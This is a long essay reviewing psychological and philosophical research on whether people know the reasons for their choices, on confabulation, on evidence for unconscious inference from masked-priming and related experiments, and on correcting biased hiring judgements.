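Their demand for consistency is fair. Someone who condemns the siblings because of the risk to their relationship should be at least uneasy about other things that put relationships at similar risk. The demand that she mention harm unprompted is more doubtful, because it assumes that a reason she fails to state wasn't hers. A student could respond to the danger in the story much as the driver responds to a van that "looked wrong". Royzman's results therefore show that most people had an objection to what the siblings did, but not how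 many based their judgment on it.

Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser approached the matter differently in 2006. Instead of asking whether people had any reason at all, they tested whether people could state the particular principles that their judgements followed. More than 300 people judged pairs of cases on a website. The two cases in a pair were as similar as possible except for one feature, and there were three such features:

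- In one case somebody causes a death by acting, and in the other by failing to act.
- In one case the death is a means to saving others, and in the other it is a foreseen side effect.
- In one case the agent touches the victim, and in the other she does not.

People tended to judge the first case in each pair more harshly. The experimenters then showed them two cases they had judged differently and asked them to justify doing so. The standard was lenient: a justification only had to identify a real difference between the cases and base the judgement on it. For action and omission, 81% of the justifications met this standard, compared with 60% for physical contact and only 32% for means and side effects.

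How well people know what guides their moral judgements depends on the principle, even when the same people make all the judgements. People tend to follow the distinction between means and side effects without knowing it, as English speakers follow the rule for ordering adjectives. Some people could state that their judgements had depended on whether the agent touched the victim, but they were unwilling to say that this mattered morally, and so rejected it as a reason.

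### Choosing a home or a film

Nisbett and Wilson's claim about strangers can be tested directly by comparing what people say about their own choices with what well-informed observers say about those choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies that did this, with 1,144 people in the final samples. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine features, such as a home's size and the amount of traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each feature. The researchers calculated from the choices how much weight each participant had actually given each feature, and compared these weights with the reports.

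A correlation of 1 would mean that someone's reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with the calculated ones, and a correlation of 0 would mean that there was no such relation. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, so they only had to name it to report their weights accurately. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82.

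People were worse at saying *how* they had combined the features. Some had weighed everything, while others had taken short cuts, such as counting every feature they cared about equally, or noting which home was better on a feature but not by how much. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which short cuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

The observers saw all of another participant's choices and were paid more for describing more accurately how she had made them, but they still did worse than she did. Their average correlation was lower by 0.17 for homes and by 0.25 for films. If people explained themselves only by applying common theories to their own behaviour, the observers should have done about as well.

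A participant might have had private information that isn't introspective, such as a memory of hating a small flat, from which she could infer that size must have mattered to her. Morris and colleagues think this can't explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of renting or of choosing films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers whose backgrounds were more like the participant's were no more accurate either. But they accept that they haven't ruled out this explanation.

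The findings would have surprised most specialists. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists predicted the average correlation for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

The setting probably made the task easier. The experimenters told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. The table also listed the considerations, which people rarely have laid out for them in real life. Paying attention to one's reasons can also change the choice. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues asked some people to think about their reasons before choosing a poster to take home. These people chose a different type of poster from the others, and three weeks later they were less happy with it. The researchers suggest that people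 who look for reasons concentrate on whatever is easiest to put into words. Paying attention to how they chose may similarly have led Morris's participants towards choices that were easy to describe, although those who used complicated methods were still fairly accurate.

The pessimistic view therefore doesn't hold in general. In at least one common kind of choice, people know a good deal about what mattered to them, and more than an informed stranger does. But people can also be sincerely and confidently wrong, and they are poor at telling when they are. In Morris's studies, individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than anyone else.

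Both sets of findings could be correct, because Morris asked about features that participants could see and had some reason to care about, while Nisbett and Wilson asked about an influence that hardly anyone would consider relevant. A participant could have reported all nine weights perfectly and still tended to pick the home on the left without noticing.

### Was position a reason or only a cause?

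Sandis thinks that Nisbett and Wilson confused two questions. They asked shoppers for the reasons for their choices, and when the shoppers didn't mention position, they concluded that the shoppers didn't know their reasons. But the reason why someone chose a thing need not be *her* reason for choosing it. Sandis points out that BSE may be the reason for a cow's death, but it makes no sense to call it the cow's reason for dying. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article about the stockings, makes the related complaint that sceptics have mistaken the psychological causes of a decision process for the process itself, and then blamed introspection for not revealing the causes.

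Position wasn't a normative reason, since the stockings on the right were no better. It could have been a motivating reason for a shopper with a bad back, who might take the nearest pair to save herself a step and would say so if asked. But the people in the experiment were looking for the best quality.

The test that separated the tennis player's stroke from her blink gives the same result, since choosing by position did not help the shoppers find good stockings. Position also fails Ladner's test for hidden motives, because the shoppers saw no point in choosing by it and thought an interviewer might be mad for suggesting it. So position was only a cause, and they were right not to give it as their reason.

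### Was sheerness a reason?

It doesn't follow that their reason was the one they gave, though Sandis thinks it often was. He calls the consideration someone acts on her "agential reason" (another name for a motivating reason), and argues that other facts can explain why she took something to be such a reason. He imagines a Professor Moody who thinks he marks essays on their merit, but whose moods affect what he sees in them. A joke that would strike him as witty on a good day strikes him as cheap on a bad one. When he marks the essay down, his reason is that the joke is cheap. His mood explains why he thinks so, but it isn't a consideration he acts on.

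On this account, being on the right made one pair look better, and the shopper chose it because it looked better. She was therefore right about her reason, even though she was wrong about the stockings. Sandis draws a parallel with an old marketing study in which housewives tried three boxes of washing powder for several weeks without knowing that the powder in them was identical. They complained that the powder from the yellow box was too strong and sometimes ruined their clothes. If they then avoided the yellow box, it was surely because they thought the powder was harsh, though they thought this only because of the box.

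Keeling doubts that the stockings example works in the same way. She finds it odd that identical pairs would look different to people from the start, and thinks it more likely that the shoppers had no reason for their preference and came up with one when asked. She adds that even if the pair on the right did look sheerer to them, they gave this too much weight when explaining their choice.

The disagreement is about timing, and an experiment could help settle it. The housewives formed their opinion of the powder over several weeks, whereas we don't know whether the shoppers thought anything about sheerness before the interviewer asked. The experimenters could have asked some people to rate how sheer each pair looked before they chose one. If the pair on the right got the highest ratings and people chose accordingly, that would support Sandis. If people rated all four pairs alike and still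 chose the pair on the right, Keeling would probably be correct.

A researcher could also let a shopper compare her pair with another in good light until she agreed that they were equally sheer. If she then lost her preference, it had depended on sheerness at least by then. If she kept the same pair and said "the knit is finer", her appeal to sheerness would look more like an excuse.

Sandis accepts this kind of test. He says that if packaging made people buy a product whatever they took their reason to be, the reason they reported would have no effect. But he is too confident that everyday reports usually pass. In his example, Frank hires Arno instead of Maureen because a bias against women leads him to believe, wrongly, that Arno types faster. Sandis says that Frank's reason is the typing and that the bias explains his belief. This is plausible if Frank would have hired Maureen on learning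 how fast she types. If he would have found another reason to reject her, his choice depended on her sex, not her typing. The landlord's remark about lateness would probably fail the same test, since he overlooked lateness in other applicants.

Sandis does accept that some people confabulate. He thinks that the students in Haidt's study had causes for their judgement but no grounds, and that people who don't notice that a photograph has been swapped may never have had a reason for their first choice. Both conclusions go further than the evidence. Someone who can't defend a judgement may still be responding to something that supports it. And a person may have preferred the first face because of its smile, even if she later explains her choice by praising the earrings on the second.

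### Why don't people just say they don't know?

Nobody forced the shoppers to give a reason. Keeling thinks that a good theory of confabulation must explain three patterns:

- People who confabulate tend to give considerations that would favour their attitude. They rarely give mere causes, such as their upbringing.
- They do this even in private. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues in 1989, people wrote down reasons after the experimenters had told them that nobody would read what they wrote.
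- They are readier to credit themselves with such reasons than other people.

The last pattern is the least certain, and Keeling admits that nobody has tested it directly. Her evidence is that people describing a recent quarrel explain their own behaviour by reasons more often than an outsider does. People also overlook their own biases. In a 2002 study, pairs of people took a supposed test of social intelligence, and the experimenters told one of each pair that she had done well and the other that she had done badly. Those with good marks thought better of the test. Both could see how the other's mark might have affected her opinion of the test, but they were less willing to believe that their own marks had affected theirs.

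This difference would be surprising if people explained themselves exactly as they explain others. Keeling proposes that people believe they *ought* to know the reasons for their attitudes, and want to have met this obligation. This wish leads them to overrate any sign that they had a reason and to ignore signs that they didn't. For example, a shopper might disregard the fact that the stockings look the same to her, or that she can't remember comparing them. Embarrassment alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since people also make up reasons when nobody is listening.

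People do seem to hold one another to such an obligation. If you say that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua and I ask why you think so, "no reason" is a strange reply. So is an account of how your eyes processed a pattern on a screen, even if it is accurate. Keeling allows for exceptions, such as cravings or beliefs that someone formed long ago. She argues that the simplest explanation of why people believe in the obligation is that it exists. This seems too quick, since people might expect reasons from each other because it is useful to do so. (The social uses of giving reasons are a separate matter.)

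Keeling also thinks the obligation supports the view that people have a distinctive way of knowing their own reasons. If someone asks what you believe the capital of Nicaragua is, you think about Nicaragua rather than about yourself, and your answer tells you what you believe. You can learn why you believe it in a similar way, by considering what there is to be said for it. A stranger can't find out your beliefs by thinking about Nicaragua. Keeling concedes that this method may be no more reliable than the methods we use to understand other people. But she denies that confabulation shows we lack it, because on her account the shoppers had no motivating reason to find.

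A good method should also let people discover when there is nothing to find, as reflection does for the man who turns on radios. A shopper can't discover this by considering the merits of her stockings, because she will think of the sheerness and the knit whether or not they played any part in her choice. She learns what she now takes to favour the stockings, but this is her motivating reason only if the same thing moved her when she chose. Morris's results suggest that this was often so when people chose homes, and they are better evidence for distinctive access than any findings about confabulation.

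### The myth of the one true motive

Hubacher Haerle thinks that sceptics make the simpler mistake of assuming that an action has only one real cause, so that if position caused the choice, whatever reason the shopper gave must be false. He calls this "the myth of the one true motive". Position and the shopper's stated motive could both have been causes in at least two ways. Position could have made the pair look nicer, which could then have led her to choose it, as Sandis also supposes. Or each could have contributed separately.

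He is surely right that discovering one cause doesn't rule out the others. In Wilson's example, a customer meets someone very overweight and later that day orders a chicken sandwich because it is healthier than a burger. The meeting may have made her think of health without making health any less her reason.

The stockings are a harder case because the interviewer asked the shopper why she preferred one pair to three others. If all four pairs looked the same to her, her liking for sheer stockings might explain why she was happy to own any of them, but not why she took the pair on the right. For sheerness to have influenced that choice alongside position, one pair must at least have seemed sheerer to her than the rest. So this version also depends on how the stockings looked to her before anyone asked.

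Hubacher Haerle says that someone knows her motive only if it was among the causes and she isn't right about this by luck. He argues that the experiments don't show that the shoppers failed either condition, and that the sceptics have to prove their case. But if sheerness did affect a shopper's choice, and she would have said "it's sheerer" even if it hadn't, she was right only by luck. He considers also requiring the motive to have been an *important* cause, but isn't convinced that this is necessary, since knowing even a minor cause may have some value. Without that requirement, a shopper could know her motive for choosing a pair of stockings while knowing nothing about the main cause of her choice.

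## What reasoning has been shown to happen without awareness?

A shopper who gives a false account of her choice may have reasoned unconsciously, but she may also have reasoned consciously and forgotten, or not reasoned at all. To show that people draw conclusions without awareness, as the cyclist seems to do overnight, an experimenter has to show that some information affected what they did and that they weren't aware of it, which has been the harder part.

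### Testing for awareness

Many experimenters hide the information. In *masking*, a word or number appears for a few hundredths of a second between strings of random characters, and most people see only the characters. In *continuous flash suppression*, one eye sees the word or number while bright patterns flash in front of the other eye. *Unconscious response priming during continuous flash suppression* explains that this method can keep something invisible for several seconds, whereas traditional masking allows only 10 to 40 milliseconds, which may be too short for a complicated process. The experimenter then looks for *priming*, in which the hidden item changes how quickly or accurately people respond to a visible one.

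The simplest way to find out whether people were aware of the hidden item is to ask them. But someone who caught a faint glimpse may say she saw nothing because she isn't sure. So experimenters often add a forced-choice test, in which people must say, for example, whether the hidden number was odd or even, guessing if necessary. If they do no better than chance, they presumably saw nothing useful. But the test can also count people as aware when they weren't. D.B., the patient with blindsight, did well on such tests while insisting that he saw nothing.

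Other tests miss awareness that people have. In a 2012 experiment, François Ric and Dominique Muller flashed two masked digits at people and later asked them which of 25 possible pairs they had just seen. Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, point out that someone who had clearly seen one digit could still get the pair wrong.

A test may also miss awareness because it involves too few people or trials. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes an analysis of 67 experiments on visual search, in which people find a target faster if the pattern around it has appeared before. None of the 67 had found significant evidence that people were aware of what they had learned, so the experimenters concluded that the learning was unconscious. Shanks and two colleagues pooled the results and found that people did slightly but reliably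 better than chance on the awareness tests. The average test had only about a one in five chance of detecting this.

Shanks mainly criticizes the practice of testing everyone's awareness, discarding the people who seem aware, and looking for an effect in the rest. He asks us to imagine an awareness test that is no better than tossing a coin. If we discard everyone who gets heads, the people left will be just as aware as the people we discarded, and any effect that depended on their awareness will still be there. Real tests are better than a coin, but each score is still partly luck, so the people with the lowest scores are, on average, more aware than their scores suggest.

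Shanks checked this with data from a visual search experiment on 40 people. Fourteen of them scored at or below chance on the first half of the awareness test, and as a group they showed a large learning effect. On the second half, nine of the fourteen did better, only two did worse, and their average was above chance, a pattern known as regression to the mean.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by using half of the test to select people and the other half to check that they were unaware. Or they can make the stimulus so faint that they don't need to exclude anyone. In the 1890s Boris Sidis moved cards so far away that people saw only a blurred dot, but people still guessed the letter or number correctly much more often than chance.

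### A masked premise

The most dependable findings concern simple material. People are quicker to say whether a visible number is larger or smaller than five if a masked number shown just before it was on the same side of five. Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues reported this in 1998, and according to *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes*, many laboratories have found it since. People may be applying the instructions to the masked number without knowing it, or they may have learned to press a certain key for 7, so that a masked 7 starts the press. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* reports that Lionel Naccache and Dehaene still found the effect after excluding learned links of this kind. So people seem to register how large the masked number is, though comparing a number with five is hardly reasoning.

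Reverberi, Pischedda and colleagues (2012), in *Deduction without awareness*, tested for an actual inference, modus ponens, which has the form "if A then B; A; so B". They recruited 54 students for their first experiment. The students saw a sentence such as "if there is a 3 then there is an 8" for two and a half seconds and had to remember it. A masked 3 then appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a visible 8, and the students had to say whether the 8 was odd or even. In the comparison trials, the masked number was one the sentence hadn't mentioned. Everything the students could see was the same, so only the hidden number could explain a difference in speed. The students answered faster when the hidden 3 supplied the second premise. Reverberi, Burigo and Cherubini (2009) had already reported a similar result.

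The other trials make a simple association between the numbers unlikely. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that a hidden 8 did not speed up responses to a visible 3, although the sentence had paired the two numbers. People learn sequences such as the alphabet forwards, which might explain that result, but it would not explain why a hidden 3 also had no effect on responses to an 8 after "there is a 3 or there is an 8" or "if there is a 3 then there is not an 8", both of which mention the 3 first.

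It is less certain that the students were unaware of the hidden number. In a second experiment, some people could detect something about it once the experimenters directed their attention to it. A third experiment found the effect even in people who couldn't. But these people were selected because they couldn't detect it, so Shanks's objection applies to them unless a separate test confirmed that they were unaware.

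The students had also consciously read the first premise, so the experiment shows at most that someone can complete an inference using a premise she hasn't noticed. That is closer to concluding that the bike ride is off without recalling your friend's habit than to waking up with the conclusion.

### Sums nobody saw

Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) claimed, much more boldly, that people can solve equations with several steps without being aware of them. In one experiment they used flash suppression to hide an equation such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" and then showed a number for people to read aloud. People read the number slightly faster when it was the right answer, though only for subtraction. According to *Definitely maybe*, this mattered to Ran Hassin, the team's senior member, because he had argued that unconscious processes can perform the same functions as conscious ones, and arithmetic that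 takes effort seemed a particularly hard test of that view.

Shanks reanalysed this experiment. Of its 42 participants, 34 scored above chance when they had to say whether the first digit of the equation was odd or even. The experimenters had excluded 25 people who appeared to be aware, and found an average effect of 15 milliseconds in the remaining 17. Shanks calculated how large the effect should have been if excluding people had only produced regression to the mean. If we measure everything in standard deviations from the average, the expected priming score is the awareness score multiplied by the correlation between the two measures:

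expected priming = 0.198 × (−0.785) = −0.155

The 17 people were well below average in awareness but should have been only a little below average in priming. Their expected priming was about 7 milliseconds, just inside the range of 6.9 to 23.4 milliseconds that is statistically compatible with the result.

Shanks calls the result "a statistical inevitability", which seems too strong. His calculation shows that regression could explain the data, not that it does. As he acknowledges, the 17 people showed more priming than the whole group's average of 11 milliseconds, although they should have shown less if regression explained the result. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell from the experiment whether anyone did subtraction unconsciously.

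Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann found a different problem in the same data in 2018. A hidden number normally speeds up responses to numbers close to it, so a hidden 2 helps with a 3 more than with an 8. If people had worked out that the answer was 2, that answer should have had the same effect, but Moors and Hesselmann found no sign of this pattern. In the same year, Hugh Rabagliati and his colleagues tested the original team's other claim, that people can unconsciously understand phrases of several words, and found no evidence for it in ten experiments.

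Ric and Muller went further by also hiding the instructions, using a masked word to tell people either to add two masked digits or just to represent them. After a hidden 2 and 3, people responded faster to a visible 5 only if the hidden instruction was to add. They would have had to read the word, switch tasks, remember what to do and do the sum, all without noticing. The effect also lasted across a gap of 1.2 seconds, although unconscious priming usually fades within a few hundred milliseconds.

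Tal and Mudrik repeated this experiment with three times as many trials and better tests of awareness. They tested 269 people to get 126 who met all their criteria, and found no effect. A second experiment that stayed closer to the original didn't find one either. Excluding so many people is more likely to create a false effect than to hide a real one, and putting back 69 of them made no difference. The negative results also fit a 2009 study by Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene, in which people could perform one simple operation on a hidden number but could not use the result in a second operation.

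### Advice based on a hidden word

These experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why some found an effect and others didn't. Handschack, Rothkirch and colleagues (2023), in *No effect of attentional modulation by spatial cueing*, call the findings "strikingly heterogeneous" even among studies that all use flash suppression. Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, therefore kept the masking the same and changed only the difficulty of the task. Forty Polish speakers gave advice that depended on a word they saw for about 32 milliseconds:

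- In the simple task, the hidden word described Edward as clever or stupid, and people said whether a friend should hire him. They gave the right answer 58% of the time.
- In the second task, people had read that Mary wanted to hire a physicist, and the hidden word described John as a physicist or an accountant. They were right 54% of the time.
- In the hardest task, Mary wanted someone with a science degree, so people also had to infer that a physicist would suit her. They were right 52% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

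A separate test asked participants whether a hidden item was a real word or a made-up one. The experimenters told them beforehand which word and which made-up word to look for, so glimpsing a single letter might have been enough to answer correctly. Participants still scored only 51%, which makes it fairly credible that they were unaware of the words.

The experiment provides no good evidence of unconscious inference, but it doesn't rule it out, because the difference between 54% and 52% could also be chance. Even in the easiest task, the hidden words didn't help much, though people were right 94% of the time when they could see the word.

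### Avoiding the bad decks

Other studies hide nothing from people and test whether they know what they have learned. In 1997 Antoine Bechara and his colleagues published results from the *Iowa gambling task*, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two of the decks pay more per card but carry such heavy penalties that players who keep choosing them lose money. The experimenters regularly stopped the game to ask players what they thought was happening, and measured how much their skin sweated. Healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat before reaching for them, before they said that anything was wrong with those decks. Patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain did not sweat in advance, and some kept choosing the bad decks even after working out which ones were bad.

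Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task in 2004 with more specific questions, asking players to rate each deck and estimate what they would win or lose by choosing it. Players who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better. Bechara's players may have known this too but not mentioned it, because nobody asked about particular decks or because they weren't yet certain.

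Specific questions can also make people notice things they would otherwise have missed, so we can't be sure that Bechara's players knew as much as Maia and McClelland's. But the original questions were too vague to show that they knew less. Whatever healthy players know, the patients' behaviour suggests that knowing which decks are bad may not be enough to make someone avoid them.

### Learning a grammar from letter strings

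In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters that looked random but had been produced by an *artificial grammar*, a set of rules about which letters can follow which. In experiments of this kind, the experimenter then tells people that there were rules and asks them to sort new strings into those that follow the rules and those that don't. People typically get about 60 to 70% right, where guessing would get 50%, and most can't say what the rules are. The paper *Unconscious knowledge* describes what people acquire as something they can use but can't put into words, like the order of adjectives in English.

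A simpler explanation may be that people can't state the rules because they never learned them. In 1984 Don Dulany and his colleagues asked people to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and the marks accounted for how well they had sorted the strings. In 1990 Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only pairs of letters did almost as well as people who had studied whole strings. So a person may notice that the pair "XV" looks familiar, and say so if asked, without knowing any grammar.

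Letter pairs can't explain all of people's advantage, though, because some of it remains when the experimenter replaces all the letters with new ones. People might still be relying on something simple, such as whether a letter occurs twice in a row.

Zoltan Dienes and Ryan Scott distinguish knowing that a string is right from knowing what makes it right. In 2005 they asked people after each answer whether they had been guessing, following an intuition, or using a memory or a rule. People did better than chance even when they said they were guessing or following an intuition. Someone following an intuition is aware that the string seems right but not of why, like the driver when a parked van "looks wrong" to her. But sorting answers by what people said about them is a form of the selection that Shanks criticises. If someone sometimes says "guess" when she half remembers a string, her guesses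 will look more accurate than they are.

### Choosing better while distracted

Ap Dijksterhuis and Loran Nordgren went much further in 2006. According to their *unconscious thought theory*, people make complicated choices better if they stop thinking about them. In one experiment by Dijksterhuis and colleagues, people read about four cars, one of which had the most good features. Some then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others spent the time on a distracting task. The people who had thought about the cars chose better when there were four facts about each car, but the distracted people chose better when there were twelve.

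Even if this result were reliable, it wouldn't show that anyone had thought unconsciously. People may form an opinion of each car as they read about it. The distracted people could stick to that opinion, while the others make theirs worse by dwelling on the few facts they remember. To rule this out, distracted people would also have to do better than people who choose immediately.

In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and his colleagues tested 399 people and found no advantage from distraction. They also combined the earlier studies and found that the positive results came from samples too small to establish the effect. They concluded there was no reliable evidence that a few minutes of distraction improve a choice.

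### Newell and Shanks, and their critics

In 2014 Newell and Shanks reviewed research on unconscious influences on decisions, including the gambling task and unconscious thought theory. They proposed that a test of awareness should be reliable and sensitive, take place as soon as possible after the decision, and ask about the information that guided it. They argued that few studies met these standards, and that psychologists had given unconscious influences far too large a role in explaining decisions.

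Ran Hassin and Maxim Milyavsky objected that Newell and Shanks treat conscious processes as the default explanation and require proof only from those who propose unconscious ones. This is a fair complaint about some of Newell and Shanks's conclusions, because an awareness test that is too weak to show that people were unaware usually can't show that they were aware either. But experimenters who claim to have shown that a process was unconscious still need a good test.

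The philosophers Ryan Ogilvie and Peter Carruthers raised a more important problem: even if people know what influenced their decision, this knowledge may not have been conscious when they decided, or may not have played a part in the decision. A gambler who can rate the decks when Maia and McClelland ask her has *accessible* knowledge about them. She may still have reached for a good deck without thinking about how good it was, as the driver signals without thinking about the cars behind. So Newell and Shanks's standards are suited to testing whether people lack access to what guides them. An experiment that fails to meet those standards is no evidence against reasons that people merely don't attend to.

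### Support or a learned link?

Even a study that met every standard for awareness might not show that anyone had reasoned. If people had done well on Remiszewski's hardest task, they might have inferred that a physicist has a science degree, but the word "physicist" might also just have made them think of science. Someone who responds faster to a 5 after a hidden 2 and 3 may have memorized "2 + 3 = 5". A gambler might sweat before touching a deck because she has lost money on it, without having concluded anything about it.

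Modus ponens is the best candidate for reasoning without awareness. But a student who memorises "if there is a 3 then there is an 8" may consciously get ready for an 8 in case she sees a 3. The hidden 3 could then trigger an expectation she had already prepared. This would explain why "if there is a 3 then there is not an 8" had no such effect, since it gives her no reason to get ready for an 8. The speed of her answer also shows only that the 8 came to mind more easily, not that she believed there was an 8.

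The same experiment included arguments such as "there is not a 3 or there is an 8; there is a 3; so there is an 8". These premises support the conclusion just as well as those of modus ponens do, but the hidden 3 made no difference. If the students were responding to the support itself, it is odd that they did so for only one form of argument. They may have found this form too hard, since people usually get such arguments right about 80% of the time, compared with 90 to 100% for modus ponens. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can also accept the result, because the mind need not have a built-in rule for every valid form of argument.

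If people are inferring, the effect should stop when they learn that a premise is false. An experimenter could test this by printing some of the sentences in red and telling the students that red sentences are false. If a hidden 3 still made them faster with an 8 after a red sentence, they would probably be relying on a learned link. But if it did not, the students might just have seen the colour and not got ready. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to hide the correction too, and Tal and Mudrik's results give little reason to think that people can act on hidden instructions.

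Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also describe someone who endures a humiliating initiation to join a fraternity and ends up liking it more than he otherwise would. They suggest he unconsciously reasons that he would be stupid to go through this for a bad club, that he isn't stupid, and that the club must therefore be good. Merely associating the club with humiliation should have made him like it less. They add that people who think they are stupid don't show the effect, as we would expect if the reasoning needs the premise that they aren't. This is closer to evidence that people form beliefs because their other beliefs support them, but it doesn't show that they were unaware of the reasoning at the time. In addition, a 2024 study in 39 laboratories ran a related experiment and failed to find an effect central to cognitive dissonance theory, which also predicts the initiation effect.

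The failed experiments with hidden numbers and words are weak evidence against the case of the cyclist who wakes up knowing that the ride is off. Those experiments tested whether people can reason from information they were never aware of. The cyclist learned about the forecast and her friend's habits consciously, and only the step from them to her conclusion was unconscious. To test that step, an experimenter could tell people both premises in the evening, stop them from thinking about the question, and find out in the morning what they believe before asking them to work it out.

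## What is lost when a reason cannot be examined?

A recruiter interviews Adam for a job managing a warehouse. She likes him and wants to hire him, but when she asks herself why, she can find only that he seemed right. In fact she is responding to his being a man. She would be upset to learn this, because she believes women manage warehouses just as well. We can grant, for the sake of argument, that his sex is her reason and not just a cause of her liking him, so that in some way she takes it to count in his favour.

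It is a bad reason, but she would have similar trouble with a good one. Suppose she had liked Adam because he listened to each full question before answering, which may be a sign that he would listen to his staff. Her liking might feel the same. Since she can't tell which reason she has, she can't keep the good one and drop the bad one.

She also can't see what counts against her ground. Her company publishes a report which finds that its male and female managers do equally well. She reads it, believes it and perhaps quotes it in meetings, but she doesn't reconsider Adam, because she doesn't know that the report has anything to do with her opinion of him. (Sally, who forgot where she had read about broccoli, could miss the news about her source in the same way.)

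She may even count the same reason twice. On the interview form she gives Adam a high mark for "authority", partly because he is a man. She then adds her general impression of him to the total, though it has the same source. Counting a reason twice could distort her judgement even if her impression came from how well he listened, because she might already have given him marks for that under "communication".

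### Critical reasoning

The recruiter can't apply what the philosopher Tyler Burge calls *critical reasoning* to her ground. *The Agential Point of View* (Sorgiovanni, 2019) explains that a critical reasoner thinks of her reasons as reasons, assesses whether they support her conclusion, and revises her reasoning accordingly.

Burge thinks some reasoning is not critical. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he holds that having a reason requires neither reflection nor understanding, and that some animals probably have reasons for some of their perceptual beliefs. He could therefore accept that the recruiter has a reason. But people can't evaluate their reasons until they know what those reasons are, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* points out. The recruiter can evaluate the reasons she can state for hiring Adam,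 but if she finds them weak, she will probably still like him.

Burge also thinks that people must know their own attitudes in a special way if they are to reason critically about them. His argument compares reviewing one's own beliefs with reviewing someone else's:

1. If I reasonably conclude that my belief in a defendant's guilt rests entirely on bad reasoning, it follows at once that it is reasonable for me to give up the belief or look for new grounds.
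2. If I reasonably conclude that *your* belief rests on bad reasoning, it doesn't follow that it is reasonable for you to give it up, because I may be wrong about what you believe and why.
3. If people knew their own beliefs only by observing themselves, they could be wrong in the same way about themselves, and the first step would be false.
4. So people must have some other way of knowing their own beliefs.

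Sorgiovanni gives a related example of a juror who realises his evidence is very weak but still believes the defendant is guilty. To get rid of the belief, the juror may have to keep imagining the defendant doing what he claims to have been doing at the time. Burge would deny that this is critical reasoning, because in critical reasoning the juror's assessment would change his belief without any such exercise.

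The philosopher Brie Gertler objects that what matters is how someone's reasons affect her belief, not how she knows about the belief. A juror might learn by observing himself that his belief rests on weak evidence and drop it immediately. Sorgiovanni replies that this isn't enough, because a juror who relies on observation could be reasonable and still wrong about his own beliefs, so it might have been reasonable for him to keep the belief he dropped.

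The recruiter's case supports both of them. If her employer shows her figures suggesting that she favours men, she may wrongly conclude that this is why she likes Adam, and so discard a good judgement. But looking inward could mislead her too, as it seems to have misled some of the people who chose stockings. Burge holds that where people have authority about their own minds, they make mistakes only when some ability malfunctions or is misused. Even if he is right, this doesn't help the recruiter much, because she may not notice the malfunction or misuse. In *Why Critical Reasoning Might Not Require Self-knowledge*, Byrd doubts Burge's claim that anyone capable of critical reasoning must be capable of self-knowledge, and complains that Burge's paper is barely connected to the relevant science.

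### Correcting a ground that introspection cannot find

The employer can look for what the recruiter bases her recommendations on without asking her. Suppose that, among candidates with test scores like Adam's, she has recommended 30 of 50 men (60%) and 16 of 40 women (40%). No single interview would reveal this difference, and each recommendation might look sensible by itself.

The figures don't prove that she favours men, because the men may have had more experience. The employer could check by comparing men and women with similar careers, or by sending her pairs of written applications that are identical except for the name. If she still prefers the men, their sex is affecting her choices, whatever she finds when she looks for her reasons.

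Even then, the figures wouldn't show why she liked Adam. If she had recommended the 50 men at the same rate as the women, she would still have recommended 20 of them. So perhaps only ten of the 30 men she did recommend were chosen because they were men, and Adam may not be one of those ten.

The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen used a comparison of this kind in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). They asked people to assess applicants for police chief who were either streetwise with little formal education or well educated but not streetwise, and they varied whether each applicant was a man or a woman. According to *empirically based search practices*, a set of university slides describing the design, people thought the men's qualifications were no stronger than the women's. But they considered being streetwise more important when a man was streetwise, and education more important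 when a man was educated.

Someone who read about a streetwise man could say that a police chief needs to know the streets, and her reason would be hard to fault. The bias appears only when we compare her answer with that of someone who read about a streetwise woman. Uhlmann and Cohen also found that the discrimination disappeared when people committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, so they could avoid acting on their bias without having to discover it.

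This finding may not be robust. *Creative destruction in science*, a later paper by Tierney, Hardy, Uhlmann and colleagues, includes replications of research on gender discrimination in hiring. But the recruiter could use the method even if most people don't share her bias. She could decide what the job requires before she opens the applications, and have a colleague remove the names.

If she does, she will be in a position like the juror's. She can state her ground, because her employer told her about it, but she may still warm to the next man she interviews. Burge would deny that she is correcting herself by critical reasoning. This hardly matters to Helen, who has also applied for the warehouse job, as long as the procedure works.

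Fixed criteria can also exclude a good reason. If nobody thought to include listening among them, the recruiter can't give Adam credit for it. Comparing her decisions could help here too, because the employer may find that the people she likes for no stated reason tend to become good managers. This evidence is limited, since the employer never finds out how the people she turned down would have done.

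### Reasons for other people

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reach most of their conclusions by intuition, and produce reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, rather than to examine their own thinking. This would explain why people are often poor critics of their own reasons. Someone trying to persuade others looks for points that support her own side, and needn't look very hard until somebody objects. Her listeners don't want to be misled, so they are likely to be more critical.

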